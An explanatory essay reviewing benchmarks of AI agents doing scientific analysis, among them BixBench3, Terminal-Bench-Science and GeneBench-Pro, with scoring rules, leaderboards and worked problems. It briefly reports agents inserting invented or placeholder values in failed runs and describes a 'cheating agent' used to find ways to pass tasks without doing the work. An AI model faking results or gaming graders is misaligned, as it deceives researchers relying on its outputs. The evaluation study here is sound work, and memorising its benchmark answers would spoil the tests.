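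A separate experiment gives some support to the idea that procedures help. In *SKILLFOUNDRY*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a library of "skills", packages of steps, settings and often working code that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of analysis. They ran a coding agent on all six MoSciBench datasets with and without the library. Its accuracy, scored by the MoSciBench paper's rule, was 43.85% without the library and 53.05% with it. The agent's code ran successfully on every task in both conditions, so the gain did not come from fixing crashes.

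In one example of how such instructions can help, Shen and colleagues asked Biomni, a biomedical agent, to combine genetic data on human height with measurements of gene activity in single cells. Without a skill, Biomni often left out a setting that filters the data, so the program scored noisy genes. With the skill, two of three runs matched the experts' output exactly. Like a wrong join, the missing filter changed the result without stopping the program. In the Corral benchmark, however, changing the scaffold had only a small effect.

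### Does exact matching reject valid analyses?

MoSciBench counts a categorical answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. Numbers, lists and coordinates must fall within a tolerance set for the task. The method is cheap and repeatable, and it doesn't depend on an LLM judge's opinion of the result. (A judge, GPT-4o-mini, separately rates from 1 to 5 how reasonable the modelling is.)

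A reference answer reflects one set of analytical choices, but other choices can also be defensible. In the relief task, an agent could measure complexity by the spread of heights, the average slope or the number of sharp edges in the image. All three measures will probably agree on the direction of a strong correlation, but they may disagree on its size or on which cell has the highest value. One reference answer given in the summary is the coordinates (3, −78), and a defensible measure could easily give a different cell.

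Shen and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much the scoring rule matters. They found that the rule in MoSciBench's official code repository differs from the one in the MoSciBench paper, so they reported scores under both. The same agent, without skills, averaged 43.85% under the paper's rule and 61.19% under the repository's, or about 39 and 54 correct answers out of 88. Switching rules therefore changed the result by about 15 tasks, three times the effect of Liu and colleagues' workflow steps. Scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same rule.

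The difference depends on the field. In cheminformatics, both rules accepted six of 15 answers, whereas in earth science the repository's rule accepted nine of 14 and the paper's rule five. The paper's rule may reject valid work, or the repository's more generous rule may accept wrong answers. Specialists would have to read the 15 disputed answers and the analyses behind them to find out.

Work on reproducing published results suggests that some of those analyses could be sound. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce social science findings and traced the sources of incorrect estimates. Most of the errors came from papers that did not fully specify their methods. A competent analyst who has to fill such gaps may get a different number from the published one.

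MoSciBench's human verification only partly guards against this. The annotators' scripts show that the reference answer is reachable, but not that every reasonable analysis reaches it. The builders could ask several specialists to analyse each task independently and set the tolerance from the spread of their results. If the specialists disagreed about the direction of an effect, the instruction would need to state more precisely which quantity to estimate.

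### What agents gain from looking at raw data

An agent can solve the relief task without looking at the images, because code can reduce each image to a number. But someone has to decide which number to compute, and looking at the image may affect that choice. Several studies since MoSciBench have tried to measure what agents gain from seeing the data.

Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *OmniScientist*, built a system that takes a raw dataset and produces a complete paper. They ran it with Claude Sonnet 5 on 36 datasets, including seismograms, tissue slides, bird recordings and 3-D scans. They also ran a "blind" version, which received only precomputed numbers, on five of the datasets. LLM judges compared the two versions' papers in random order and preferred the full system's paper 85% of the time.

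In the seismology case, the full system used the raw record to examine about 1,500 seismograms, half labelled as earthquakes and half as noise. In one trace labelled as noise, it found a sudden onset followed by a gradual decay, a shape more typical of a seismic event. It then wrote a detector and found similar bursts in 163 of the 750 noise traces (21.7%). The blind version instead investigated whether the shape of a signal's frequency spectrum reveals an earthquake's depth, but had to change its plan because the data lacked fields it needed.

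A figure caption in *OmniScientist* describes the 163 traces as real events, but the analysis shows only that they contain coherent bursts, which could have other causes, such as local disturbances. The rate also ranged from 0 to 65% across seismic networks. A seismologist would need to check the traces before anyone corrected the labels.

The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. It rests on five datasets, and the judges were two small language models, not specialists in those fields. The largest gain, 2.8 points out of 10, was in "multimodal grounding", where a system that never sees the raw data is bound to do badly. Li and colleagues report in their abstract that all seven criteria improved, but their detailed results show no difference in factual accuracy. The two versions also investigated different questions, so the judges were partly comparing the questions. Their preferences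 suggest that access to raw data leads to papers that seem more significant, but not that it makes the conclusions more accurate.

A cleaner comparison keeps the question fixed, as *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) does by giving 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, the same 1,116 questions with and without the accompanying image. Its questions are isolated tasks, but Gandhi, Bolliet and Zubeldia (2025) kept the task fixed in a longer analysis in *Enhancing Agentic Autonomous Scientific Discovery with Vision-Language Model Capabilities*. They wrote ten problems in which an agent receives a dataset and a standard model of it, and must discover which other model generated the data. One dataset contains a spectral line with a dip in the middle, while the standard model predicts a single smooth peak.

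In the full system, one agent writes the code and draws a plot, and a model that can read images inspects the plot and suggests what to investigate. This system solved seven of the ten problems with GPT-4o as the inspector and eight with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the same two models received summary statistics instead of plots, each solved five. Agents that wrote code without an inspector solved two or three. The text-only versions tended to get average values right but miss features such as a second peak or a regular pattern in the errors. The comparison between plots and summary statistics is well matched, but a difference of two or three problems is small, and the models are old.

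Gandhi and colleagues also describe an error that the program did not report but that was visible in a plot. An agent computed the expected pattern of temperature variations in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. In the plot, the main peak was in the wrong place and far too high. The inspecting model detected the problem, and a debugging agent traced it to one line of code that applied a scaling factor twice.

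That worked because cosmologists know where the peak should be. A wrong join between datasets is harder to spot, because a scatter plot of mismatched relief and rainfall looks like a plot of two unrelated quantities. Drawing each dataset on a map would be more useful, because if the relief data were misaligned, mountains would appear in places known to be flat.

More recent models still make many mistakes with laboratory images. *LabOPBench* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 756 questions that combine images with details of an experiment. Without external tools, the models scored between 28.8% and 45.8%. Questions about processing after an experiment seemed especially hard. They often require relating an observation to earlier operations and the state of the sample. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the open-ended answers.

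OpenAI tested newer models on similar material in November 2026. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese news report, the tasks come from real experiments and were prepared with Ligo, an enzyme design company. Agents must interpret instrument readings and images of gels, bacterial colonies and cells, and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

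Some of the remaining errors come from misreading the image. In one task, GPT-6 Astra missed some bacterial colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. The two mistakes partly cancelled out, so the total understates how badly it read the plate. A grader that checked only the number, with a generous tolerance, might have passed it.

DeepTech also describes an error much closer to MoSciBench's alignment failures. The task was to choose a bacterial colony using PCR. This method copies stretches of DNA, which then show up as bands on a gel. GPT-6 Astra correctly distinguished two patterns of bands but matched them to the wrong experiments, so it chose the wrong colony.

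## BixBench3 and Terminal-Bench-Science: redoing scientists' own analyses

MoSciBench checks one final answer per task, so a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. Biologists often publish the intermediate files of an analysis along with their conclusions, so an agent's work can be checked stage by stage. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) had agents redo the analyses in 20 biology papers from the raw data. A program compared each file an agent produced with the scientists' version. The benchmark's developers work for Edison Scientific, which develops AI agents for research.

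Another benchmark from August 2026, Terminal-Bench-Science, also uses work that scientists have already done, but each of its tasks has its own tests.

### How a study becomes a graph of files

Each BixBench3 task asks for between 4 and 14 artifacts, which are files that an analysis produces, such as a table of genes. There are 138 artifacts across all the tasks. Koch and colleagues arrange them in a graph that branches from the raw data towards the final results, with each artifact placed after the ones it depends on. Of the 138, 56 come directly from the raw data, 44 are two stages away and 38 are three or more.

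The tasks average 67 GB of raw data, and the largest has 241 GB. Sixteen involve data on gene activity, and six combine several types of molecular data. In one fruit fly task, for instance, the agent must combine a map of where certain proteins attach to DNA with measurements of gene activity at different places in the genome.

A paper qualified if its raw data were public, at least four of its artifacts were available for grading, and the analysis looked feasible within 24 hours on a machine with 32 processors. An AI pipeline screened the papers and drafted the tasks for people to review. The researchers then ran some of the models on each task and fixed the problems they found in the instructions, data or grading.

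The agent receives the research objective, the raw data, the methods it should use and an exact description of every file it must produce. It can install software and download public reference data, such as a genome. A language model screens the agent's other web requests and blocks access to the original paper and its processed results.

### From sequencing reads to pathways

One task comes from a study in which Naim and colleagues compared normal roundworms with two strains that lack a working copy of the gene *tcer-1*. The agent starts with sequencing reads, which are short sequences from the worms' messenger RNA. Cells make messenger RNA when they use a gene, so more reads from a gene generally mean it is more active.

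The agent trims unreliable letters from the reads, matches the reads to the worm genome and estimates how many came from each gene. It also adjusts for differences in the number of reads per sample. The result is a count matrix with one row per gene and one column for each of the nine samples, three from each group of worms.

A statistical program then compares each mutant strain with the normal worms and produces a gene table. For each gene, the table lists the change in activity as log₂(mutant ÷ normal), where +1 means that activity doubled and −1 that it halved. It also lists a p-value adjusted for testing thousands of genes at once. From this table, the agent extracts the genes whose activity at least doubled, or at least halved, in both strains with an adjusted p-value below 0.05.

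In many studies, the next step is pathway enrichment, which tests whether the changed genes are concentrated in a known biological process. Suppose 400 of an animal's 20,000 genes changed, and 100 of the 20,000 belong to a pathway for fighting infection. By chance, about two of the 400 would belong to that pathway. If 12 do, the pathway is enriched, and the biologist has a lead on what the mutation affects.

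In the third stage of the roundworm task, the agent instead runs a parallel analysis of small RNAs, some of which silence genes, and looks for genes whose small RNAs fell while their messenger RNA rose. It must produce 14 files in all. If it mixed up a mutant sample and a normal one at the start, the later programs would still run, but the measured differences between the groups would shrink and genes would drop out of the lists.

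### When a file counts as a match

The grading program uses up to four measures, depending on what the file contains:

- Rows and columns: the F1 score, 2M / (2M + E + O), where M is the number of matching entries, E the number of extra ones and O the number omitted. If the scientists list 100 genes and the agent lists 100, of which 80 are the same, the score is 0.80.
- Numbers: Lin's concordance correlation, 2s_xy / [s_x² + s_y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²], where s_xy is the covariance of the two sets of values, s_x² and s_y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages.
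- Labels, such as cell types: an F1 score for each label, averaged over the labels.
- Regions of the genome: an F1 score that counts two regions as the same if they overlap enough.

Concordance is stricter than ordinary correlation because it also penalises differences in scale. If the published values are 1, 2 and 3 and the agent's are 2, 4 and 6, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1 but the concordance is only 0.36.

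The program multiplies the measures that apply to a file, and the file passes if the product is at least 0.80. A list graded only on its genes can pass with an F1 score of 0.80. A matrix graded on rows, columns and numbers fails if it scores 0.92 on each, because 0.92³ is 0.78. Missing or unreadable files score zero. A task's score is the share of its artifacts that pass, and a model's overall score is its average over the 20 tasks.

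To set the threshold, Koch and colleagues asked specialists to rate 25 artifacts from one model, GLM 5.2, on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 4 or more meant that any differences from the published file did not change its main interpretation. Artifacts with these ratings had an average program score of 0.80, which became the threshold. The specialists' ratings and the program's scores agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

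The pass mark of 0.80 is the average score of the acceptable artifacts, so some of them would fail unless they all scored exactly 0.80. A threshold chosen to separate good artifacts from bad ones would probably be lower, although that depends on how many bad artifacts it would let through. The published scores may therefore understate how much usable work the agents produced.

### Scores, running time and cost

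In the original comparison, 13 models attempted each task once, all using the same simple scaffold. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 0.48, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite produced no files that passed. An average attempt took 6.8 hours, used 102 million tokens (chunks of text the model reads or writes) and cost $43. The longest attempts ran for the full 24 hours, and the maximum token use and cost were 1.07 billion tokens and $525. Koch and colleagues note that models needed only 11 to 18 minutes on average for the problems in CompBioBench, an earlier test of isolated biology analyses.

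The leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) includes models added since then:

| Model | Added in 2026 | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 0.523 | $59.27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with fallback | September | 0.515 | $65.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 0.502 | $42.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 0.492 | $44.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 0.480 | $33.88 |
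| Kimi K3 | August | 0.470 | $15.34 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | 0.470 | $13.46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | August | 0.406 | $41.17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | September | 0.369 | $1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | August | 0.248 | $129.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | August | 0.000 | $0.35 |

The top scores are too close to support a ranking. Reproducing one more task in full would add 0.05 to a model's score, more than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The costs are more informative, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most expensive model and had one of the lowest scores, while GPT-6 Luna scored much higher for less than a hundredth of the price.

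Small differences on single tasks deserve the same caution. On the fruit-fly task, GLM 5.2 scored 0.50 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.25, a difference of one file, since the task index for Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* lists only four artifacts for that study. Koch (2026), in a shorter article on the company's website also titled *BixBench3*, takes this difference as a sign of distinct expertise.

Claude Opus 5 lost much of its score to formatting errors. In one task, the instructions specified column names such as "col0_tpm", but the model used names like "Col-0", and the grader treated those columns as missing. Excluding the three tasks with such errors, it scored 0.455, compared with 0.458 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 17 tasks. A wrong column name is a problem if another program has to read the file, but it doesn't show whether the model can analyse sequencing data.

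### Why later files fail only slightly more often

Averaged over the 13 models, 30% of the artifacts made directly from raw data passed, compared with 24% of those three or more stages away from it. If each stage independently had a 30% chance of success and also needed a correct result from the stage before, fewer than 3% of third-stage artifacts would pass.

| Stages from the raw data | Typical artifact | Number | Observed pass rate | Prediction for independent stages |
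|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Count matrix | 56 | 30% | 30% |
| Two | Table of changed genes | 44 | 44% | 9% |
| Three or more | Enriched pathways | 38 | 24% | 3% or less |

One explanation is that many runs fail entirely. If an agent can't install the software or never finishes processing the reads, its files fail at every stage. If it gets past that point, most of the later stages may go well. The rate would fall from 30% to 24% over two further stages if 30% of runs produced a good first file and each later stage then succeeded about 89% of the time. Averaging over models has a similar effect, because the two weakest failed almost everything at every stage.

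The record of failures supports this explanation. GPT-5.5 labelled each run with any of ten types of failure. Stopping early was twice as common in the lowest-scoring quarter of runs as in all runs, and repeating a failed command without changing approach was 2.2 times as common. Of the 65 runs in the top quarter, one stopped early and none kept repeating a failed command. Failed installations, missing data and invented or placeholder values were also more common in the low-scoring runs. Using the right method with the wrong settings was less common in those runs, probably because a run has to get fairly far before it can make that mistake.

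GPT-5.5 saw the grades before it assigned these labels, which may help explain why models with higher scores so consistently received fewer labels (rank correlation −0.92). It was also one of the 13 models tested. The finding about early stopping is probably sound, though, because early stopping is easy to verify from the trace.

Second-stage artifacts passed most often, at 44%, which whole-run failure can't explain. Grading may be part of the reason. If every count in an agent's matrix is half the published value, the matrix can lose marks for its scale, but the ratio between mutant and normal worms stays the same, so the gene table can still be correct. The artifacts at each depth also come from different mixtures of studies, and some studies are much harder than others. Koch leaves the 44% figure out of the web article and describes a general decline with depth, and the manuscript's abstract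 combines the first two stages into a single 36%.

The size of the raw data seems to matter more than the depth of the task. Models averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data and 0.34 on those with 50 to 100 GB, but only 0.10 on larger ones. A long first stage leaves less of the 24 hours for fixing mistakes, and temporary files can fill the disk. Koch and colleagues suggest that large datasets and long chains both give early errors more time to accumulate. They could test this by giving agents the published count matrix and asking only for the later files, as Horstmann and colleagues did with the fruit-fly videos. If pass rates on those files rose sharply, the main problem would be processing the raw data.

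### What strict matching leaves out

This kind of grading, like MoSciBench's exact matching, can reject a sound analysis that used different software or cut-offs. Koch and colleagues therefore prescribe the methods. In the roundworm task, the instructions specify the program for each step, often with its version and settings, and the group to use as the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can decide which questions or analyses are worth pursuing.

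This is a considerable restriction, because Shi and colleagues found that models often chose unsuitable analyses for causal questions, and BixBench3 removes most opportunities to make that kind of mistake. The benchmark does match a common way of working, in which a scientist decides on the plan and delegates the execution. The best model in the original comparison scored 0.48, which means it executed about half of such a plan well enough by the benchmark's standard.

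The other drawback is that errors in the source papers become part of the answer key. If the scientists swapped two samples by mistake, an agent that labels them correctly will produce different values and may fail. An agent may also fail if the paper's methods section leaves out a filter that the scientists applied. Koch and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Horstmann and colleagues found bugs even in peer-reviewed code, and 16 of the 20 sources in BixBench3 are preprints, which scientists post before journal review. But most of the preprints date from the second half of 2025 or from 2026, so models are less likely to have seen the results in training.

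The trial runs during construction probably caught some of these errors, since an artifact that every model gets wrong in the same way is worth rechecking. But Koch and colleagues do not report that anyone reproduced all 138 artifacts from the instructions, as MoSciBench's annotators did for their tasks. The highest achievable score could therefore be well below 1.

### The first BixBench: questions about an analysis

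*Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) describes the original BixBench, which was built from 53 analyses collected from working bioinformaticians. Each analysis included a hypothesis, data, code and a verdict on whether the results supported the hypothesis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted questions about each analysis, and analysts approved, edited or rejected them, which left 296 questions. The benchmark gave agents the data and tested them on their answers.

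When agents had to answer in their own words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 17% of the questions right and GPT-4o got 9%. On multiple-choice versions, both did slightly better than guessing, and about as well as when they answered from memory without analysing anything. When the researchers added a "not enough information" option, the models chose it so often that they did worse than guessing. If a model can score about as well without the data, a correct answer is poor evidence that it did the analysis.

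Matching whole files makes lucky guesses very unlikely, because an agent can't guess thousands of gene counts. Invented values should also fail, whereas a reader might not notice them in a written report. But questions can require a conclusion without specifying the method, while BixBench3 never requires the agent to interpret its results.

Models have since improved greatly on the original questions. *GPT-Rosalind Delivers Domain-Specific AI for Drug Discovery* reports a 75.1% pass rate for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model. If the scoring was comparable, the first benchmark is no longer very difficult for models.

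### Terminal-Bench-Science: 920 proposals, 70 tasks

BixBench3 covers only biology and applies the same few measures to every study. Terminal-Bench, a project known for testing software agents, took a different approach with Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. Researchers at Stanford University lead the benchmark, and scientists from many institutions contribute tasks based on their own work. Terminal-Bench-Science lists 19 tasks from the life sciences, 17 each from the physical and mathematical sciences, nine from engineering and eight from the Earth sciences.

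Scientists submitted 920 proposals, and reviewers approved 464 of them. Contributors then built 386 tasks, of which 70 entered the benchmark, or 7.6% of the original proposals. Reviewers looked for realistic scientific work that a program could check objectively and that the best current models could not easily do. Specialists in the field checked the science, technical reviewers checked the tests, and a final reviewer checked the overall quality.

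According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, the process also includes trial runs by three kinds of agent. A leading model attempts the task, an "oracle" run confirms that a solution exists, and a cheating agent looks for ways to pass without doing the work. The oracle run guards against impossible tasks, and BixBench3 has no published equivalent.

Buntz (2026) explains in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* that agents work in a self-contained computer environment and that hidden tests, which differ from task to task, grade the files they submit. In one task, the agent uses satellite images to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained, following a written protocol from experts. In another, it must prove a mathematical inequality in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

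The Lean task avoids BixBench3's trade-off, because the checker accepts any valid proof and the instructions don't have to prescribe a method. A task on the cosmic microwave background leaves some scientific judgement to the agent, which must work out why a standard model fits the data badly and design an extension that removes the error. The lake task is closer to BixBench3, since the protocol largely determines the right answer. But in all of them, a scientist has chosen the problem. Terminal-Bench-Science's developers want agents to do technical work so people can concentrate on questions, hypotheses and interpretation.

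Each model attempted every task three times, for a total of 210 attempts per model. At release, Claude Opus 5 had the highest resolution rate (the share of attempts that passed), at 30.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 reached 21.4%. Scores are low partly because the developers calibrated the tasks to be hard for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a score of 30% does not mean that agents would fail 70% of the computational work in a typical laboratory.

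### Later scores

The 30% record lasted only a few weeks. The table compares the public leaderboard, as Snorkel AI showed it in October 2026, with the figures that Anthropic published in Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* in September and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* in November:

| Model | Public leaderboard | Anthropic's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 74.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.1% | 68.1% |
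| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.4% | 24.7% |

Claude Mythos 5.2, a restricted-access version of Fable 5.2, scored slightly higher, at 75.3%. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on a science workflow benchmark, up from 22.4% for its predecessor. The 22.4% figure matches GPT-5.6 Sol's score here.

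The two figures for Fable 5.1 differ by almost 13 points, although Anthropic's results for the two older models agree with the leaderboard. Differences in the settings or scaffold may be responsible. Fable's safeguards route some biology queries to a different model, but differences in how the two evaluations handled these queries can't alone explain the gap, because Fable 5.1 scored 38.6% in the life sciences on the leaderboard, close to its overall 40%.

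The leaderboard gives GPT-6 Astra's score a margin of 3.2 points, which is the standard error if all 210 attempts are independent. But three attempts at the same task are not independent, because an agent that succeeds once will probably succeed again. If all three always had the same outcome, there would be only 70 independent results and the standard error would be 5.6 points. Even then, the rise from 30% to about 75% would be much too large for chance to explain.

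Task selection could explain a little of it. Tasks kept because two particular models found them hard will be somewhat easier for an equally good model with different strengths. Claude Fable 5, which was not one of the two, scored only 21.4%, so this effect was probably modest. The tasks and their grading code are also in a public repository, so later models could have been trained on them. The developers plan to add harder tasks and retire those that agents have mastered.

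BixBench3 scores have barely moved over the same period. GPT-6 Astra passed three times as many attempts as GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench-Science, but on BixBench3 it scored 0.492 against Sol's 0.480. BixBench3's simpler scaffold may hold newer models back, whereas Terminal-Bench-Science runs most of the leading models in their developers' own coding agents. Safeguards may also hold scores down because the benchmark is entirely biology, and the "fallback" in Fable 5.1's entry suggests that an older model did some of its work. Or the models may be approaching the limit of what anyone could reproduce from the instructions. Edison Scientific could test this last possibility by having biologists redo a few of the 20 analyses from the same instructions, and by checking the artifacts that no model has matched.

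## GeneBench-Pro: simulated data with one recoverable answer

GeneBench-Pro, which OpenAI released in June 2026, lets agents choose their methods, whereas BixBench3 specifies them to avoid disputes over method. Its 129 problems cover genetics and related areas of biology and medicine. Each requires a result that a scientist might act on, such as the size of a gene's effect or the risk that a couple will have an affected child. OpenAI simulated all the data so that it could check whether the files support a single answer.

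### Why sound analyses disagree

Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data on football players and referees and asked them whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables, and their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. Neither the analysts' expertise nor peer ratings of their work explained the spread.

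Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) found something similar in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* when they sent brain scans from 108 people to 70 teams, who tested the same nine hypotheses. No two teams used the same sequence of steps. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant effect. A benchmark that accepted only one answer for each of those five would have marked at least a fifth of the teams wrong on each.

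A long analysis makes this worse. Suppose there are six points at which an analyst must choose a method, and 80% of defensible choices at each point match the designer's. If every choice affects the result and the choices are independent, the share of sound analyses that pass is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

An agent that never made a scientific mistake would score 26% with six choices, 51% with three, and only about 5% with 13. The calculation is pessimistic, because many differences in method barely change the final number. If half of the mismatches were harmless, the score for six choices would be 0.9⁶, or 53%. That ceiling would still be low, and readers couldn't tell from the scores whether the ceiling or a lack of ability was holding an agent back.

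In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) argue that many biology benchmarks based on real data have this flaw, and that pass rates therefore fall as the chain of choices gets longer, no matter how well the agents reason.

### How OpenAI builds a problem

Each problem consists of data files and a short prompt. The prompt defines the estimand, the exact quantity the agent must estimate, but does not describe the steps for estimating it. The agent works without internet access in an environment with Python, R and common genetics software.

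Li and Ho count a choice as a decision point if the data allow a careful analyst to make it correctly and a plausible wrong choice would materially change the answer. Opening files and fine-tuning settings don't count. The problems have between 3 and 13 decision points, with a median of 6. An answer passes only if every number the prompt asks for falls within its tolerance.

An example from the first version, *GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026), shows how the grading works. It simulates a study of LDL cholesterol with 520 invited people and 60 genetic variants. The agent must find the variant most strongly linked to untreated cholesterol and estimate its effect. Some people take statins, which lower their readings. Only 235 attended the blood test, and those with high cholesterol were more likely to attend. Two of the variants have faulty data.

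In the simulation, each copy of variant 42 raises cholesterol by 10.8 mg/dL. Because of sampling error, the intended analysis gives an estimate of 9.96. The grader accepts answers within 0.40 of 9.96, so an agent that reported the true value of 10.8 would fail. However, an agent could arrive at 10.8 only by luck, because the files do not contain enough information to recover it.

Li and Ho then checked which changes to the analysis affected the result. The answer still passed, as it should, when they estimated untreated cholesterol without people's own reports of statin use (9.86) or left out age, sex and body mass index at that stage (10.27). It failed when they left out prescription records (9.28), ignored who attended the test (8.28), or analysed the raw readings without either correction (4.56).

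One of the failures is harder to justify. An analysis that made all the main corrections but left the control variables out of the last step gave 10.63, which is outside the tolerance but closer to the simulation's true value than the reference answer is. The simulation assigns variant 42 independently of age, sex and body mass index, so leaving them out should make the estimate less precise without biasing it. Geneticists normally include such variables, but the prompt doesn't ask for them, so grading still depends partly on convention even though simulation reduces the number of acceptable answers.

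### The DRX1 example: risk after a negative test

One of GeneBench-Pro's ten public problems concerns carrier screening. For a recessive condition, a person with one faulty copy of a gene is a healthy carrier. If both parents are carriers, each child has a one in four chance of being affected. Screening tests miss some carriers, so a negative result leaves a residual risk of being a carrier.

When one detection rate applies to everyone, the residual risk is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd), where p is the share of people who are carriers and d is the share of carriers that the test detects. For ABCA12, a gene linked to an inherited skin disorder, the testing company Labcorp (2026) reports that about 1 person in 443 is a carrier and that the test detects 99% of carriers. The risk of being a carrier after a negative result is therefore about 1 in 44,200.

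The problem about DRX1, an invented disease gene, is much harder. The agent receives five tables, which OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro Case Study* (2026) describes in full:

- Screened adults: 800 people, half in the group labelled AFR (African ancestry) and half in EUR (European ancestry).
- Potential partners: 500 people, of whom only 179 have completed a test.
- Controls: 2,320 samples whose carrier status is already known.
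- Targets: the four places in the gene that the test examines.
- Measurements: 13,196 rows of raw test readings.

The agent must report the carrier frequency in each ancestry group and among the partners. It must also report the residual risk for an AFR adult with a negative test, and the chance that this person and a randomly chosen partner conceive an affected child.

In stage 1, the agent decides who tests positive for any of three kinds of faulty copy: a single-letter change, a deletion, or a "founder" version inherited from a common ancestor. Similar DNA elsewhere in the genome can produce false deletion signals, which the agent must exclude using a quality score. Two markers identify the founder version only if both are on the same copy of the chromosome, and the pair counts once. Among the 400 AFR adults, 10 test positive for the letter change, 31 for the deletion and 3 for the founder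 version, or 11% in total.

**Stage 2: correcting for the test's errors.** The controls show that, in AFR samples, the test detects 91% of letter changes, 73% of founder versions and only 52% of deletions. It also reports a deletion in 5% of people who are not carriers. For each kind of faulty copy k, the agent solves

qₖ = pₖsₖ + (1 − p)fₖ,

where qₖ is the share of people who test positive, pₖ the share who really carry that kind, sₖ the detection rate, fₖ the false-positive rate and p the total share of carriers. For deletions, qₖ is 31/400, or 0.0775. The solutions are 0.0275 for the letter change, 0.0625 for the deletion and 0.0102 for the founder version, so about 10.0% of AFR adults are carriers.

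**Stage 3: calculating the risks.** The residual risk is the share of people who are carriers but test negative, divided by the share of all people who test negative:

[0.0275 × (1 − 0.908) + 0.0625 × (1 − 0.52) + 0.0102 × (1 − 0.733)] / (1 − 0.11) ≈ 0.0396.

A negative test lowers the risk of being a carrier only from 10% to 4%, and missed deletions account for about 85% of the remaining risk.

The partners need a different correction because testing was uneven. The agent sorts all 500 partners into 16 groups by ancestry, family history, clinic and date of collection. It estimates the carrier rate in each group from the completed tests, then weights each group by its full size. This gives an overall carrier rate of 27.9%, so the couple's risk is ¼ × 0.0396 × 0.2792 ≈ 0.00277, or about 1 in 360.

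OpenAI ran 29 incomplete or mistaken analyses on the same files, and all of them failed. The table shows six:

| Analysis | Residual risk | Carriers among partners | Couple's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0396 | 0.279 | 0.00277 |
| Assumes that the test detects 95% of carriers | 0.0037 | 0.185 | 0.00017 |
| Counts imitations as deletions | 0.0560 | 0.223 | 0.00312 |
| Ignores false positives | 0.0863 | 0.326 | 0.00703 |
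| Uses one average detection rate for the residual risk | 0.0302 | 0.279 | 0.00211 |
| Ignores the date of collection | 0.0396 | 0.141 | 0.00140 |
| Estimates the rate for tested partners only | 0.0396 | 0.274 | 0.00272 |

The mistakes would matter in a clinic, because assuming a standard 95% detection rate makes the couple's risk look 16 times lower than it is. The last analysis in the table gets the couple's risk within the grader's tolerance and fails only because its estimate for the partners is off by 0.005, when the tolerance is 0.003.

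The partner calculation may also have more than one defensible answer. One group contains 130 of the 500 partners but only six completed tests, so about a quarter of the final estimate depends on six people. One more positive test among them would raise the estimate by roughly 0.04 before any correction, about 14 times the tolerance. Many statisticians would consider six tests too few and borrow information from similar groups, which could easily give an answer that falls outside the tolerance. OpenAI's 29 alternatives don't include this approach.

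### What the outside reviewers found

Eleven specialists, from graduate students to professors, reviewed 84 candidate problems. OpenAI withdrew two that had fatal flaws and included the other 82 in the benchmark, many after changes.

In a problem about whether two traits share genetic causes, a reviewer found that OpenAI's reference program did not properly implement the standard method, so an agent that applied the method correctly could have failed. In another problem, about when two populations mixed, the grader required agents to assign each stretch of DNA to one ancestry. The reviewer pointed out that an agent could reasonably use probabilities instead to reflect uncertainty, and OpenAI changed the grading to allow this. A problem about families had a wrong formula in the simulation, which made the genetic scores of parents and children less alike than they should have been.

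Knowing exactly how the data were generated therefore doesn't protect against bugs in the program that generates them or in the one that calculates the reference answer. The remaining 47 problems had no outside review. If they have fatal flaws at the same rate as the reviewed problems, two in 84, about one of them would be unusable. Li and Ho don't report how many of the reviewed problems needed smaller repairs. The scores provide no evidence that the unreviewed problems are unfairly hard. The strongest standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 34.1% of attempts on them and 25.7% on the reviewed ones, although OpenAI did not choose the two groups at random.

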